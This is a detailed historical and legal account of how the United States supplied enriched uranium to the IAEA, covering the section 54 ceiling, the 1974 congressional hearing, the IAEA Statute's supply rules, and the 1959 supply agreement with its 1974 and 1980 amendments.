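ceiling = 5,000 + x

The Soviet Union offered 50 kg and the United Kingdom 20 kg, which brought the ceiling on US transfers to 5,070 kg. The pool could have held 5,140 kg, 98.6% of it from the United States.

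The matching rule let the United States add a kilogram for each one that other members contributed, which gave Washington a low-risk way to challenge Moscow publicly. If other countries had offered 5,000 kg between them, the American ceiling would have risen to 10,000 kg and the American share of the pool would have fallen to two thirds. With very large offers, that share would have approached one half. But the AEC was only "authorized" to match, so other members could not count on the extra uranium, and the deadline left them less than three years to make an offer.

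Congress later authorised 500 grams of uranium-233 and three kilograms of plutonium as well. It kept the IAEA's uranium-235 limit at 5,000 kg for seventeen years, since the agency's customers mostly wanted fuel for research reactors and never came near the limit. Euratom wanted fuel for power stations, and Congress gave it a separate ceiling and raised it as demand grew. By 1974 that ceiling covered the fuel for 35,000 megawatts of generating capacity, which Erlewine estimated at about 585,000 kg of contained uranium-235, more than a hundred times the IAEA's allowance.

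### The 1974 hearing

The limit became a problem when the agency received its first requests for power-reactor fuel. Mexico wanted it for two reactors and Yugoslavia for one, and both preferred to deal through an international body. The Joint Committee heard the following estimates from the AEC on 30 April 1974, for fuel over the reactors' lives:

| Request or limit | Contained uranium-235 |
|---|---|
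| Mexico, two reactors | 24,400 kg |
| Yugoslavia, one reactor | 12,400 kg |
| Total requested | 36,800 kg |
| Ceiling on supply through the IAEA | 5,070 kg |

One reactor would have used more than twice the ceiling. The AEC asked Congress to delete the ceiling and rely on the limits of the AEC's production capacity. Erlewine argued that commitments now came from individual supply contracts, and that a limit written into law took too long to change. The AEC had submitted this proposal in October 1973, the subcommittee held its hearing about six months later, and the AEC needed to sign the contracts by 30 June.

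Senator Joseph Montoya, who chaired the subcommittee, saw that Congress would learn of commitments only after the AEC had made them. He also disliked the chosen route, and asked about Mexico and Yugoslavia, "Do you think they should call the shots for us?" Erlewine offered to tell the committee about each request in advance and to accept an informal ceiling. Montoya's worry about timing was reasonable, since an official's promise to consult binds his successors much less than a statute does.

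Representative Chet Holifield had a different objection. Enrichment plants used a lot of electricity, and the AEC sold enrichment at roughly cost, so he saw the sales as exports of scarce power at little profit. The country had just been through an oil embargo, and he did not want to give away "the last bucket of water" before someone had dug another well. Representative Craig Hosmer replied that the three contracts would use very little American capacity (about 0.7%, by Erlewine's figure) and that nearly all foreign sales went directly to individual countries anyway. Refusing these customers would save little electricity and send business to competitors. According to Dwight Porter, the deputy American representative to the IAEA, the Soviet Union and France had both offered to supply Mexico.

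Hosmer had the stronger argument about the ceiling. Holifield's argument applied to every enrichment contract with a foreign customer, but the ceiling affected only those made through an international organisation. His argument would have been a good reason to raise prices or build another plant, and both men wanted more capacity.

The AEC also wanted to avoid replacing the legal ceiling with a new one in the agreement with the IAEA. The Statute requires a member to deliver "without delay" any material it has made available when the agency asks for it. The AEC's contracts, however, required customers to commit eight years ahead. If 36,800 kg had counted as material made available, the agency could perhaps have demanded it immediately. Section 121 made this worry more serious, because an AEC policy has no force while it conflicts with a treaty. The AEC therefore preferred to leave the original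 5,070 kg for research reactors and supply the rest under a separate provision.

### What Congress enacted instead

The committee drafted a substitute bill that would have raised the IAEA's ceiling to 75,000 kg, about twice the pending requests, and let the AEC set later amounts by submitting them to the Joint Committee for thirty days. The AEC supported the change. The final act, *Public Law 93-377*, became law on 17 August 1974, seven weeks after the AEC's target date for signing.

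Section 54 today keeps the original authorisation of 5,000 kg and the matching formula, along with a procedure Congress added for going beyond them. It contains neither the 75,000 kg figure nor a simple repeal. The AEC could set other amounts and periods in writing if it first sent them to Congress and waited sixty days while Congress was in session. Congress could block a new amount by passing a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each house but does not go to the president. The atomic energy committee had to report its views to both houses within the first thirty days.

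According to papers on the bill in the Ford Library, only an act of Congress could raise the ceiling before 1974, while afterwards a higher amount would take effect unless Congress objected in time. This meant that the agency's opponents, rather than its supporters, now had to win votes in both houses. Congress gave up less than the AEC had asked, because it still learned of each increase beforehand and could block it.

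The Supreme Court upset this bargain in 1983 with *INS v. Chadha*, a case about a law that let either house of Congress overrule the attorney general's decision to let a deportable person stay in the country. The Court held that when Congress changes people's legal rights and duties, it must pass a measure through both houses and present it to the president. A concurrent resolution passes both houses but is not presented to the president, so the veto in section 54 fails the same test.

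In 1985 Congress fixed the equivalent provision in section 123 by replacing the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which does go to the president. The change appears in the U.S. Code notes. Section 54 still provided for a concurrent resolution in July 2024.

A court might strike out only the veto from that provision, so that the executive could set a new amount after sixty days and Congress could stop it only by passing a law. Or it might conclude that Congress would never have delegated the power without the veto, and strike out both. An increase would then need an act of Congress, as it did before 1974. The first outcome seems more likely. The Atomic Energy Act has a separability clause, the usual way to preserve the rest of a statute when part of it is struck down, and in *Chadha* the Court left the attorney general's power in place after it removed the veto. If so, the executive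 still has the power that Congress gave it in 1974, without the check that Congress demanded in return.

Congress abolished both the AEC and the Joint Committee in the 1970s, and the AEC's functions eventually passed to the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A later addition to section 54 requires an NRC export licence for distribution abroad, except for small quantities for samples, instruments and emergencies, which may not exceed 500 grams a year to any recipient.

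### Section 123 review today

Congress has also made the review of agreements for cooperation much stricter since 1954.

| | 1954 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the agreement | AEC | Secretary of state, with the energy secretary's concurrence |
| Guarantees from the other party | Three | Nine |
| President's written finding | Promotes the common defence without unreasonable risk | The same |
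| Review in Congress | 30 days before the Joint Committee | 30 days of consultation with the two foreign affairs committees, then 60 days before Congress |
| How Congress can stop it | Pass a law | Enact a joint resolution |

The sixty-day review applies to military agreements and to those that cover reactors of more than five thermal megawatts or their fuel. Six of the nine guarantees date from 1978, when Congress tightened the Act to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A state without such weapons must now accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The United States can demand its material back if such a state explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, and any reprocessing of the material needs US approval. The president may waive a guarantee if he finds that insisting on it would seriously harm non-proliferation or endanger the common defence. An ordinary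 agreement can take effect without a vote in Congress, but one with a waiver takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution in favour of it.

The IAEA agreement was due to expire in 2014, and its extension that year followed the ordinary procedure. The State Department had to assess whether the agreement met each requirement of the Act, explain whether its safeguards were adequate, and attach a secret annex drawing on intelligence. Obama submitted the extension on 29 January. Because only days in session count, it could not have cleared both review periods before the end of April. The two foreign affairs committees had to hold hearings during the sixty-day period and recommend approval or disapproval, but neither house had to vote.

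The US agreement with South Korea was due to expire on 19 March 2014, and the two governments had not finished negotiating its replacement. Congress passed an act, which became law on 12 February, authorising the president to extend the old agreement by up to two years "notwithstanding section 123". That extension needed majorities in both houses to pass, whereas stopping the IAEA extension would have required majorities in both houses, and then two thirds of each if Obama had vetoed the resolution.

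## The IAEA Statute's rules on contributed materials

Congress decided how much uranium the AEC could offer the IAEA. Once the uranium is offered, the IAEA Statute governs where it is kept, who can call for it, who receives it and who pays. In 1954 the drafters planned an agency that would hold its own stock. By 1956 they had also given it the power to tell members to deliver material from their own stocks.

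### From a bank to a call on members' stocks

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed a bank of nuclear material. According to the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), an internal account written for the conference on the Statute, the governments principally involved, which had to include the Soviet Union, would begin jointly contributing natural uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles. An international agency would impound, store and protect the material, and Eisenhower was confident that scientists could make it safe against surprise seizure. The agency's more important job would be to allocate the material to peaceful uses, especially electricity in regions short of power. He expected the first contributions to be small, and saw an advantage in being able to start before anyone had agreed on worldwide inspection.

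Eisenhower also wanted the agency to "begin to diminish the potential destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles". This gave the agency a reason to take physical possession of contributed material, since a government that stored its own contribution could put it back into bombs. An agency that only supplied reactors had much less need to store the material itself.

The first American outline kept the bank, and the first function it gave the agency was to receive and store atomic materials. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Meyers, 1954) records that officials agreed in late February 1954 to show the outline to Britain, Canada and France as a statement of views that was "not rigid". John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, handed it to the Soviet ambassador on 19 March.

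Molotov replied in April that such small contributions would not reduce the material going into weapons. The United States answered that it had never intended the agency to control atomic weapons. That answer was a sensible way to keep the talks going, but it gave up the best argument for a central stock.

That summer Washington decided to go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary, and revised its outline for a small group of friendly governments. In this version, which it never published, the agency acted more as a broker than as a pool. The *Preliminary Outline of an International Atomic Energy Agency*, another early paper, similarly describes an agency that would "arrange for" nuclear materials. It would organise and verify shipments from contributors to projects, and might take custody of material later. Members with stocks would have been required, or at least expected, to make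 reasonable amounts available.

A British draft also made the agency more of a clearing house than a bank. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, explain that a bank possesses the material, while a clearing house only arranges its transfer from one country to another. (Bernhard Bechhoefer ran the AEC branch that dealt with the agency, and Eric Stein was a law professor who had advised the American negotiators.) The United States, Britain and Canada then wrote a text that allowed both arrangements and sent it to the rest of the group in March 1955.

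The Soviet Union changed its position too, more than once. In July 1955 it offered 50 kg but wanted suppliers to deliver directly to the states that asked. By October it favoured an agency that took custody of the material and controlled its use. In the twelve-nation talks that began in February 1956, it proposed an amendment that would have let the agency store only token quantities, according to Wadsworth (1956), *Report of the Chairman, United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting*. These positions would be consistent if Moscow wanted strict control over a very small stock. It eventually accepted compromise wording that left a pool possible. James Wadsworth, who led the American delegation, told Dulles that the agency would keep material from weapons stockpiles only if the nuclear powers later agreed among themselves to deliver it.

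Bechhoefer and Stein thought the Statute "clearly authorizes the Agency to be a 'bank' and contemplates such a result". In a footnote, they wrote more accurately that the agency acts as a bank only for material that a supplier asks it to store, and that everything else goes straight from contributor to recipient. *Supply of Nuclear Materials*, an early article in the IAEA's bulletin, calls the agency a bank "for the flow of materials between Member States", which is closer to a clearing house.

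### Offering material

Seventy states signed the Statute on 26 October 1956. Amendments have since enlarged the Board, but the text the IAEA publishes today has the same rules on offering, storing and delivering material as the treaty as first registered (United Nations, *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1957).

Article IX lets each member decide how much to offer and leaves the terms to agreement with the agency, so a member can refuse to offer anything or hold out for terms it likes. The Board can limit how much natural uranium and thorium the agency accepts, so that producers cannot unload a surplus on it, but the drafters gave it no such power over enriched uranium or plutonium. Bechhoefer and Stein concluded that, in theory, the agency has to take any amount of these once the two sides have agreed on the price and the details of the transfer. The South African delegate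 defended this at the conference, arguing that a right to refuse such material would defeat the agency's disarmament purpose.

Each member notifies the agency of the quantity, form and composition of the materials it is prepared to supply. The first notice is due within three months of joining. Unless the Board decides otherwise, each offer covers the next calendar year, and later notices are due by 1 November.

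One-year offers suited suppliers who wanted to see how well the agency worked. Bechhoefer and Stein considered them somewhat unrealistic, because a reactor needs fuel for its whole life and American agreements with single countries generally promised at least five years' supply. Eisenhower had already made an offer that went beyond one year. His message, which AEC chairman Lewis Strauss read out on the last day of the conference, offered 5,000 kg of the 20,000 kg of uranium-235 that the United States had set aside in February for friendly nations. It would be delivered "as they are required for Agency approved projects". The agency would therefore receive a right to call on American uranium, which would stay where it was until a project needed it.

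Until then the United States had deliberately not named a quantity, even though the Indian delegate had openly challenged it to do so in the spring. Wadsworth wanted to keep his bargaining power while India was still objecting to the safeguards. He advised Dulles to have a substantial figure ready for the September conference, but to settle the full extent of American support only after the agency had proved itself. This was a good tactic because a supplier has the most influence over the rules before it promises anything.

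### Delivery and storage

A contributor chooses whether to store its material at home or, if the agency agrees, in an agency depot. But once it has notified the agency of an offer, it no longer decides who gets the material. When the agency asks, the contributor must deliver "without delay" to another member whatever quantity the agency specifies from the amount offered. The agency also chooses the place and method of delivery and verifies the quantity delivered.

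The agency has a weaker claim on material for its own use. It can call only for what is "really necessary" for work in its own facilities. According to Bechhoefer and Stein, the drafters added "really" at Soviet insistence to restrict the agency to immediate needs.

Article IX also provides that the Board decides how the agency uses contributions. A member cannot require the agency to keep its material separate or choose the project that receives it. Bechhoefer and Stein apply this rule to material stored at home as well, because the rule's purpose was to make everything available for every approved project. They thought the agency was free to agree to a contributor's request for a particular use, but left open whether it could accept a condition such as keeping the material out of a certain region. A cautious contributor would settle such conditions before notifying the agency of an offer,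 because afterwards it can change the quantity only with the Board's approval or by waiting for the offer to expire.

It is unclear what anyone could do if a member refused to deliver. The General Conference can suspend a member that persistently breaks the Statute, by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. Disputes about the Statute go to the International Court of Justice, but only states can be parties to cases there, so the agency could not sue. Bechhoefer and Stein believed that another member could sue only with the refusing state's consent, unless both had already accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. Wadsworth wrote that the spring draft followed wording in another agency's constitution, which the United States read as requiring no consent. Australia had complained, apparently correctly, that the draft was ambiguous.

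If a contributor does use a depot, the agency must protect the material against the weather, theft or diversion, sabotage and forcible seizure. It must also spread its stocks so that no country or region holds a large concentration, as the American consultants had proposed in 1946. Its guards count as agency staff, who may not take instructions from any government. Bechhoefer and Stein doubted that Vienna was suitable for a store and suggested an island, where guards could dump the uranium into the sea if someone attacked.

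### Services, equipment and facilities

Under Article X, which is a single sentence, members "may make available" services, equipment and facilities that could help the agency. It does not require members to give yearly notice or deliver on request, and it does not ban earmarking. A member that lends a laboratory can reserve it for one project and refuse the next, as long as it keeps to any contract it has signed. That contract would also have to settle who owns the equipment.

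The drafters probably treated uranium differently because, unlike laboratories, uranium of a given enrichment is interchangeable regardless of who supplied it. The agency can also acquire its own facilities when those available in an area are inadequate or offered on unsatisfactory terms. In principle this gives it an alternative to a difficult contributor, but the agency would need money to do so, and Bechhoefer and Stein thought an agency enrichment plant unlikely for many years.

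### Projects

Under Article XI, a member that wants material applies to the agency and explains the purpose and extent of its project. The agency may send experts to examine the project. Before approving it, the Board must consider whether it is useful and feasible, whether the applicant has the plans, money and staff to carry it out, and whether its safety standards are adequate. The Board must also consider whether the applicant can get what it needs elsewhere, and how to distribute the agency's resources fairly, given the special needs of "under-developed areas".

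Approval needs only a simple majority, so a contributor on the Board can lose the vote and still have to supply the uranium. The negotiators had considered giving large contributors more votes, but their experts could not find a reliable way to value different kinds of contribution. They also considered permanent seats, but all eight governments in the early group wanted one. The United States seems to have accepted majority voting partly because it expected to win. Wadsworth expected reliable supporters to hold at least 13 of the 23 seats on the first Board, and 12 votes would be enough even if every member voted. His forecast covered "the foreseeable future", but the treaty had no expiry date, and amendments later added more elected members.

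After approval, the agency and the applicant sign a project agreement. It allocates the material and provides for its transfer directly from a depot or the contributor's own store. It also covers safety, disputes and rights in any inventions. The applicant promises that the assistance will not further any military purpose, and accepts safeguards.

The contributor has another chance to bargain at this stage. If a member supplies the material, the project agreement must set out the terms that the applicant and that member have arranged. The Statute has no rule for what happens if they fail to agree. On a strict reading, the duty to deliver without delay still applies, but a reluctant supplier could drag out the talks over price or conditions.

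### Safeguards attached to the project

Article XII gives the agency the right to examine a project's reactor design, demand records and reports, and approve the chemical processing of used fuel. Its inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" needed to account for the material. Bechhoefer and Stein called these powers unprecedented. They apply to the recipient, and supplying uranium does not subject a contributor's own plants to inspection. The Soviet delegate complained that controls on recipients alone would fall mainly on poorer countries, and argued that suppliers should accept them too.

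Delegates spent about half of the conference's debates on safeguards, and India led the opposition. India objected most to the agency's control over the plutonium that reactors produce, which it thought would give the agency permanent power over members' economies. Under the compromise, a recipient may keep the plutonium it can use for research or in existing reactors or ones under construction, and the agency can require it to deposit the rest. The agency must return the deposit promptly when the state wants it for one of those uses. Bechhoefer and Stein expected states to deposit most of their plutonium, because there were few peaceful uses for it. The deposit requirement is the only rule that lets the agency take custody of material from a state that has not offered any.

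If inspectors find a violation, the Board calls on the recipient to correct it and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the recipient does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can suspend supplies, including those from a member, and call for the material's return. The Statute gives the contributor no separate right to recall its uranium, so it would have to obtain one by agreement. Bechhoefer and Stein pointed out that recovery ultimately depends on the recipient's cooperation.

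The drafters never defined "military purpose". France proposed confining it to nuclear explosions and the toxic effects of radioactive products, which would have allowed agency fuel in a submarine, but withdrew the proposal. India suggested excluding any state with a military programme, because agency uranium would free that state's own uranium for weapons. Inspectors cannot address this valid objection by accounting for the agency's material alone. A contributor who agreed with India could vote against a project in such a state, but would have to deliver the material if the majority approved it.

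### Who owns the material

None of the articles on supply settles who owns the material. The drafters wrote of making it available, and of custody and possession. Bechhoefer and Stein found other words that might have helped, such as "withdraw" and "return", equally inconclusive. The three legal positions that pooling can involve therefore change hands at different times:

| Where the material is | Custody | Allocation | Title |
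|---|---|---|---|
| In a member's stocks, not offered | Member | Member | Set by the member's own law |
| Offered, stored at home | Member | Board | Probably still the contributor's |
| In an agency depot | Agency | Board | Depends on the terms of the contribution |
| Delivered to a project | Recipient | Fixed by the project agreement | Depends on the agreements |
| Surplus plutonium deposited by a recipient | Agency | Recipient can recall it for permitted uses | Probably still the recipient's |

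Bechhoefer and Stein praised the omission because it let the Board fit each transaction to national law. They thought the legal form was relatively unimportant as long as the safeguards worked. For preventing diversion they were largely right, since an inspector does the same job whether the recipient has bought the uranium or leased it. The legal form matters more to a contributor that wants its material back. If the agency mixed several contributions in one depot, the contributor could recover at most an equivalent amount. Under its agreements with single countries, the United States leased fuel for research reactors and sold it for power reactors, but Bechhoefer and Stein doubted that either form would suit the agency.

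### Reimbursement and charges

Article XIII requires the Board to make an agreement to reimburse a member for whatever it furnishes, including equipment and services, unless the Board and the member agree otherwise. The two sides negotiate the price, so a member can refuse one it considers too low. The agency does not have to pay every supplier the same.

Article XIV divides the agency's costs into two groups. All members share the administrative expenses on a scale based on UN dues. These expenses include staff, meetings, safeguards on projects, and the storage of fissionable material that no project is using. Recipients pay for the rest through charges that the Board sets for materials, services, equipment and storage. The charges go into a separate fund, which the agency uses to pay the members that supplied the materials, services and equipment.

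The General Conference approves the budget by a two-thirds majority, and most of its members had no prospect of an early power project, so they would have had little reason to pay for guarding a large idle stock. This was another practical argument for leaving uranium with its owners until a project needed it.

The agency could not raise its charges very far either, because adding the cost of storage and safeguards would have made its fuel more expensive than the same fuel bought directly from the United States. Bechhoefer and Stein suggested that suppliers could subsidise the agency by selling to it below cost, but the minimum price that Congress set a few months later largely ruled this out for the United States. Voluntary gifts of money can reduce the charges, and the agency can also borrow. The conference voted 49 to 9 against a Soviet proposal to remove the borrowing power. Members are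 not liable for the agency's loans, however, so lenders would have had to rely on its income.

### What no member has to do

Wadsworth told Dulles that the major suppliers would not have to furnish fissionable material, take part in a pool, put their agreements with other countries under the agency's supervision, or accept any form of inspection. Their only specific commitment would be to pay a share of the administrative budget, which he expected to be small. Bechhoefer and Stein add that Article VIII loosely commits members to share information they themselves judge helpful. Members also give yearly notice of what they are prepared to supply, but presumably that can be nothing.

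A member that wants to supply uranium can do so without going through the agency. In November 1954 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, said that the agency would control only material that members had earmarked for its projects. Any state could transfer material to another without the agency's consent. By the time Bechhoefer and Stein wrote, the United States had negotiated agreements with 39 countries.

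Even a seat on the Board does not require a contribution. The August 1955 draft reserved the unelected seats for states that contributed, but the next draft used technical standing and region as the criteria instead. At the conference, Denmark and Iran proposed making contributions a criterion again. The South African delegate asked how anyone would evaluate them, and the two countries later withdrew the proposal.

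A member state may withdraw once the Statute has been in force for five years, or at any time if it will not accept an amendment. It must still honour its contracts under Article XI after withdrawing, so Bechhoefer and Stein advised suppliers to specify in advance that their duty to deliver would end if they withdrew over an amendment.

Wadsworth thought Soviet negotiators had tried to ensure that membership would not require substantial sacrifice. The Statute did not require substantial sacrifice from the United States either.

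## The US–IAEA agreement: custody, price and continuing control

The Statute requires the agency and each contributor to agree on price, storage and delivery. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom each signed such an agreement with the agency on 11 May 1959, and the IAEA published all three in *The Texts of Three Agreements for the Supply of Materials* (1959). The Soviet agreement has nine short articles and took effect on signature. The British agreement is an exchange of letters. The American agreement is an agreement for cooperation under section 123, so it needed a written finding by the president and had to be before the Joint Committee for thirty days. It came into force on 7 August, according to *Agreement between the U.S. and The International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959), a copy of the text kept by the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

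In 1959 the United States kept little control over the uranium after export, but by 1980 it could veto most of what a new recipient might do with the material.

### What the United States promised to supply

In Article II the United States undertook to make available 5,000 kg of contained uranium-235, the amount Eisenhower had offered in 1956, and to match whatever other members offered before 1 July 1960. Congress had authorised the AEC to match those offers but had not required it to, so the agreement went further than the statute. The matching promise added little to the US commitment, because the other members had offered only 70 kg and had less than fourteen months left to offer more. Article II also refers to "such additional quantities" as the United States might authorise from time to time, but this did not oblige it to supply any more.

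The agency could use the uranium for any "Agency activity", meaning any peaceful project run by the agency itself, or by members under its aegis or with its help. The United States kept no right to choose among projects. It also accepted the Statute "as amended from time to time", so if the members changed the rules for projects, the new rules would apply to American uranium too. However, the agreement covered only the materials on the Statute's list of special fissionable materials in 1959, and any addition needed American consent.

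The uranium could be enriched up to 20%, and the parties could agree to go higher for research reactors, materials-testing reactors and research in general. This exception covered most of the demand, which came from research reactors, and the United States had begun exporting weapon-grade fuel for those the year before. Power reactors needed only a few per cent, so the limit applied mainly to customers who did not need to exceed it. The quantity limit did not separate safer from more dangerous material either, since 5,000 kg of contained uranium-235 could mean 25 tonnes of uranium at 20% or about 5.6 tonnes at 90%.

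### Price

The AEC would charge the IAEA the price it published for American users. In 1957 Congress had made that price the minimum for foreign sales, and the agreement made it the maximum as well. The agreement preserved the AEC's authority to give the IAEA up to $50,000 worth of material a year for peaceful research or medical therapy, but did not require the AEC to make a gift in any year.

The Soviet Union based its prices on the lowest international price at the time of delivery. The British promised terms at least as good as those they offered any other foreign customer. With one dominant exporter, all three rules probably gave similar prices. Craig Hosmer told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1974 that the Soviet government had no basis for pricing enrichment and copied the American price. He was defending American sales and may have exaggerated, but an AEC official at the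 same hearing put the Soviet price only about 10% below the American one.

### Storage, delivery and liability

The United States kept the uranium in its own stores until the agency needed it. On request, it would deliver the material to the agency or, "in its behalf", to whichever member the agency named. Nothing in the agreement let the United States refuse a particular member. But the two sides had to agree on compensation, the form and composition of the material, and a delivery schedule. Like the Statute, the agreement has no rule for what happens if they cannot.

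The United States would also accept used fuel for reprocessing, on terms still to be agreed, and give the agency either the recovered uranium and plutonium or an equal amount. At the agency's request, the United States could buy plutonium that agency projects had produced, though only for peaceful use. For natural uranium and other reactor materials, which private companies sold, the American government mainly offered to help the agency find a seller. It might supply them itself if no company offered reasonable terms.

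All three suppliers wanted to avoid responsibility for the uranium after delivery. The United States did not warrant that anything it supplied would suit a particular purpose, and it made the agency or the member that received the material responsible for its use. Any lease had to release the lessor from liability. Under the Soviet agreement, the agency took on all liability for what it received, but if the uranium went straight to a member, neither the agency nor the Soviet government was liable. The British, who offered the least, were the most cautious and would not deliver anything until both sides had arranged to protect Britain against third-party claims.

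| | United States | Soviet Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 offered | 5,000 kg, plus a match for other members' offers | 50 kg | 20 kg |
| Enrichment | Up to 20%; more for research if both sides agree | Up to 20% | Up to 20%; more for research if both sides agree |
| Price | AEC's published domestic charge | Based on the lowest international price at delivery | As good as the best offered to any other foreign customer |
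| Storage until delivery | United States | Soviet Union | United Kingdom |
| Liability after delivery | No warranty; the user is responsible; leases must release the lessor | Agency liable for what it receives; neither agency nor supplier liable after direct delivery to a member | None for the supplier, with prior protection against third-party claims |
| Exit | Fixed term of 20 years, with no clause for leaving early | One year after either side gives notice | End of any calendar year after 1960 in which Britain gives notice |

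Of the three agreements, only the American one bound the supplier for long enough that a power company could have relied on it in its planning. The Soviet Union could leave on a year's notice, and Britain could withdraw its offer in December and have no further obligation within weeks. None of the agreements has a rule for what happens to uranium already delivered once the agreement ends.

### The agency's guarantee

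The 1954 version of section 123 required three guarantees from the other party, and the agency gave all three in Article V. It guaranteed that it would maintain the Statute's safeguards, that no one would use the material, equipment or facilities for weapons or any other military purpose, and that no one would transfer them except in accordance with the Statute and the agreement. The agency gave these guarantees only "to the full extent of its statutory powers". This limit was reasonable because a government that makes a section 123 agreement makes promises about its own conduct, whereas the agency was making promises about its members' conduct. It could inspect, report and suspend supplies, but it could not stop a government that was determined to cheat.

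The ban on military use covered what the United States supplied but not plutonium made with it, so the protection for plutonium came from the Statute. The guarantee did not mention information, although under Article III the United States might supply design drawings and specifications. The United States also had no right to approve the onward transfer of its uranium. It relied on the agency to apply the Statute and on its single vote on the Board.

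The other suppliers asked for less than the United States did. The British made the agency responsible for safeguards from the date of delivery, and the Soviet agreement provides only that the material "shall be used as provided for in the Statute".

### The 1974 amendment

On 12 February 1974 the parties signed a short amendment, which the IAEA published as *An Amendment to the Agreement for Co-operation* (1974). They deleted the paragraph on price, including the mention of free material, and the paragraph on reprocessing. They also extended the term from twenty years to fifty-five. The text gives no explanation, but the longer term was probably a response to requests from Mexico and Yugoslavia for power-reactor fuel, since the AEC estimated that the reactors would run for thirty years and the original agreement would have expired in 1979.

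Deleting the price rule also suited the AEC, because it now made its commitments in supply contracts. Abraham Friedman, who ran the AEC's international programmes, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that these contracts used the AEC's published price at the time of delivery, so the government could change the price without renegotiating. The IAEA was no longer assured of paying no more than American users.

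The reprocessing change had a larger effect on who decided what happened to plutonium. At the hearing in April, Dwight Porter said he assumed that Mexico would send its used fuel to the United States for reprocessing, and that Mexico would then decide what to do with the plutonium, under IAEA safeguards. A month later the amendment took effect and the United States no longer had to accept the fuel. Neither the arrangement Porter described nor the amendment gave Washington a say over the plutonium.

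The AEC planned to rely on the old sentence about additional quantities to supply the power reactors. Friedman said the United States would have to add the new amounts "unilaterally" to avoid the Statute's duty to deliver without delay. This approach would let the United States supply uranium through the agency without promising it to the agency beforehand.

### The 1980 annex

Congress tightened section 123 in 1978, so the parties had to amend the agreement. Several of the new guarantees concern what a state does on its own territory, and the agency could not give them on behalf of its members. The parties therefore added an annex of "United States criteria" for the supply agreements that recipients would sign (IAEA, *A Second Amendment to the Agreement for Co-operation*, 1980). The amendment took effect on 6 May 1980.

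The parties attached the annex to Article IV, which had always made exports by American companies subject to American law. The new sentences add that this law includes the criteria in the annex. The agency had already accepted that American law applied, so it was formally agreeing to a fuller description of that law. The annex is broader than Article IV because it defines a supply agreement to cover any later agreement with the United States for supply under the agreement for cooperation, including supply by the government.

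| Decision | Under the 1959 agreement | Under a supply agreement covered by the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive material | Any member whose project the Board approves | States without nuclear weapons only if all their nuclear activities are under safeguards |
| Onward transfer | Allowed if consistent with the Statute and the agreement | Only with US consent |
| Reprocessing used fuel | Agency approves the process | US consent needed as well |
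| Enriching the uranium further | No specific rule | Below 20% with US consent; to 20% or more only if the supply agreement provides for it |
| Storing separated plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium | No US approval needed | Only in facilities the United States has accepted in advance |
| Physical protection | No specific rule | Recipient must meet an agreed standard |
| If the agency cannot apply safeguards | No specific rule | American safeguards, or others the governments agree on |
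| After a breach | Board can suspend supplies and call for return | United States can also stop cooperating and demand return |

The condition on safeguards partly addresses India's 1956 objection that agency uranium could free a state's own uranium for weapons, because inspectors who watch every nuclear activity in a country would see its own uranium too. But the condition applies only to states without nuclear weapons, so a nuclear-armed state can still receive American material for a civil reactor while it runs a weapons programme.

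A case from a bilateral agreement shows why inspecting only the supplied material was not enough. In the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Proposals for International Cooperation in Nuclear Energy* (1975), Friedman described the small research reactor that the United States had supplied to Israel. Running around the clock, it would make about 2.5 grams of plutonium a year, so it would take two thousand years to make the 5,000 grams or so that he said a sophisticated weapon needed. Friedman added that France had supplied Israel with a larger reactor without safeguards. The IAEA's inspectors could account for all the plutonium from the American reactor and still learn nothing about the French one. Under the annex, the United States could not supply such a state through the agency until the other reactor was also under inspection.

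The parties also rewrote the agency's guarantee. The 1959 text banned use for atomic weapons and "any other military purposes", which arguably left room for a civilian nuclear explosion, such as one to dig a canal. The new text bans use for any nuclear explosive device and also covers material produced with American supplies. The United States had obtained a similar understanding on explosives from Israel in the exchange of notes that Friedman presented in 1975.

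In 1974 Porter had conceded that the agency had no mandate to guard nuclear material, as opposed to detecting its diversion. The annex puts that duty on the recipient. Anyone storing 5 kg or more of highly enriched uranium had to use vetted staff, and guards in close contact with armed or other response forces. Someone with 10 kg or more at between 10 and 20% needed constant surveillance and a physical barrier, and with the same amount below 10% it was enough to control access. The dividing lines are the two percentages Hafstad had used in his memorandum of 1954. (The parties dropped this schedule in 2014 in favour of newer IAEA recommendations, when they extended the agreement to 95 years.)

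Six weeks after the annex took effect, Congress relaxed the limits on quantity. Under an act of June 1980, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, quantity limits in agreements for cooperation do not prevent the United States from exporting more low-enriched uranium to parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 treaty under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The act covers only limits in agreements, so on its wording the separate ceiling in section 54 stayed in place. American policy was moving from limiting how much material a country could receive to limiting what the country could do with the material.

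### Why the controls follow delivered material

A supplier usually loses control of goods on delivery, but the United States kept control by making the recipient state agree to the conditions beforehand, in its own supply agreement. Section B of the annex requires every supply agreement to keep its rights and obligations in force for the material, equipment and facilities supplied, and for any special nuclear material used in them or produced through them, "including subsequent generations". These rights and obligations last until the agency has ended safeguards on the material.

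If a state buys an American reactor under such an agreement and fuels it with Russian uranium, the American conditions cover the uranium, because it was used in the reactor, and the plutonium that forms in the fuel. If the state extracts that plutonium, with American consent, and uses it to fuel a second reactor of its own design, the conditions also cover the plutonium made there, as a later generation. The state would also need American consent to sell any of this material abroad, and Washington could refuse unless the buyer accepted the same terms.

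The recipient's obligations are in the supply agreement, so they do not depend on the agreement for cooperation remaining in force. Obama (2014) assured Congress in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Third Amendment* that the key non-proliferation controls would continue to apply if the agreement for cooperation ended.

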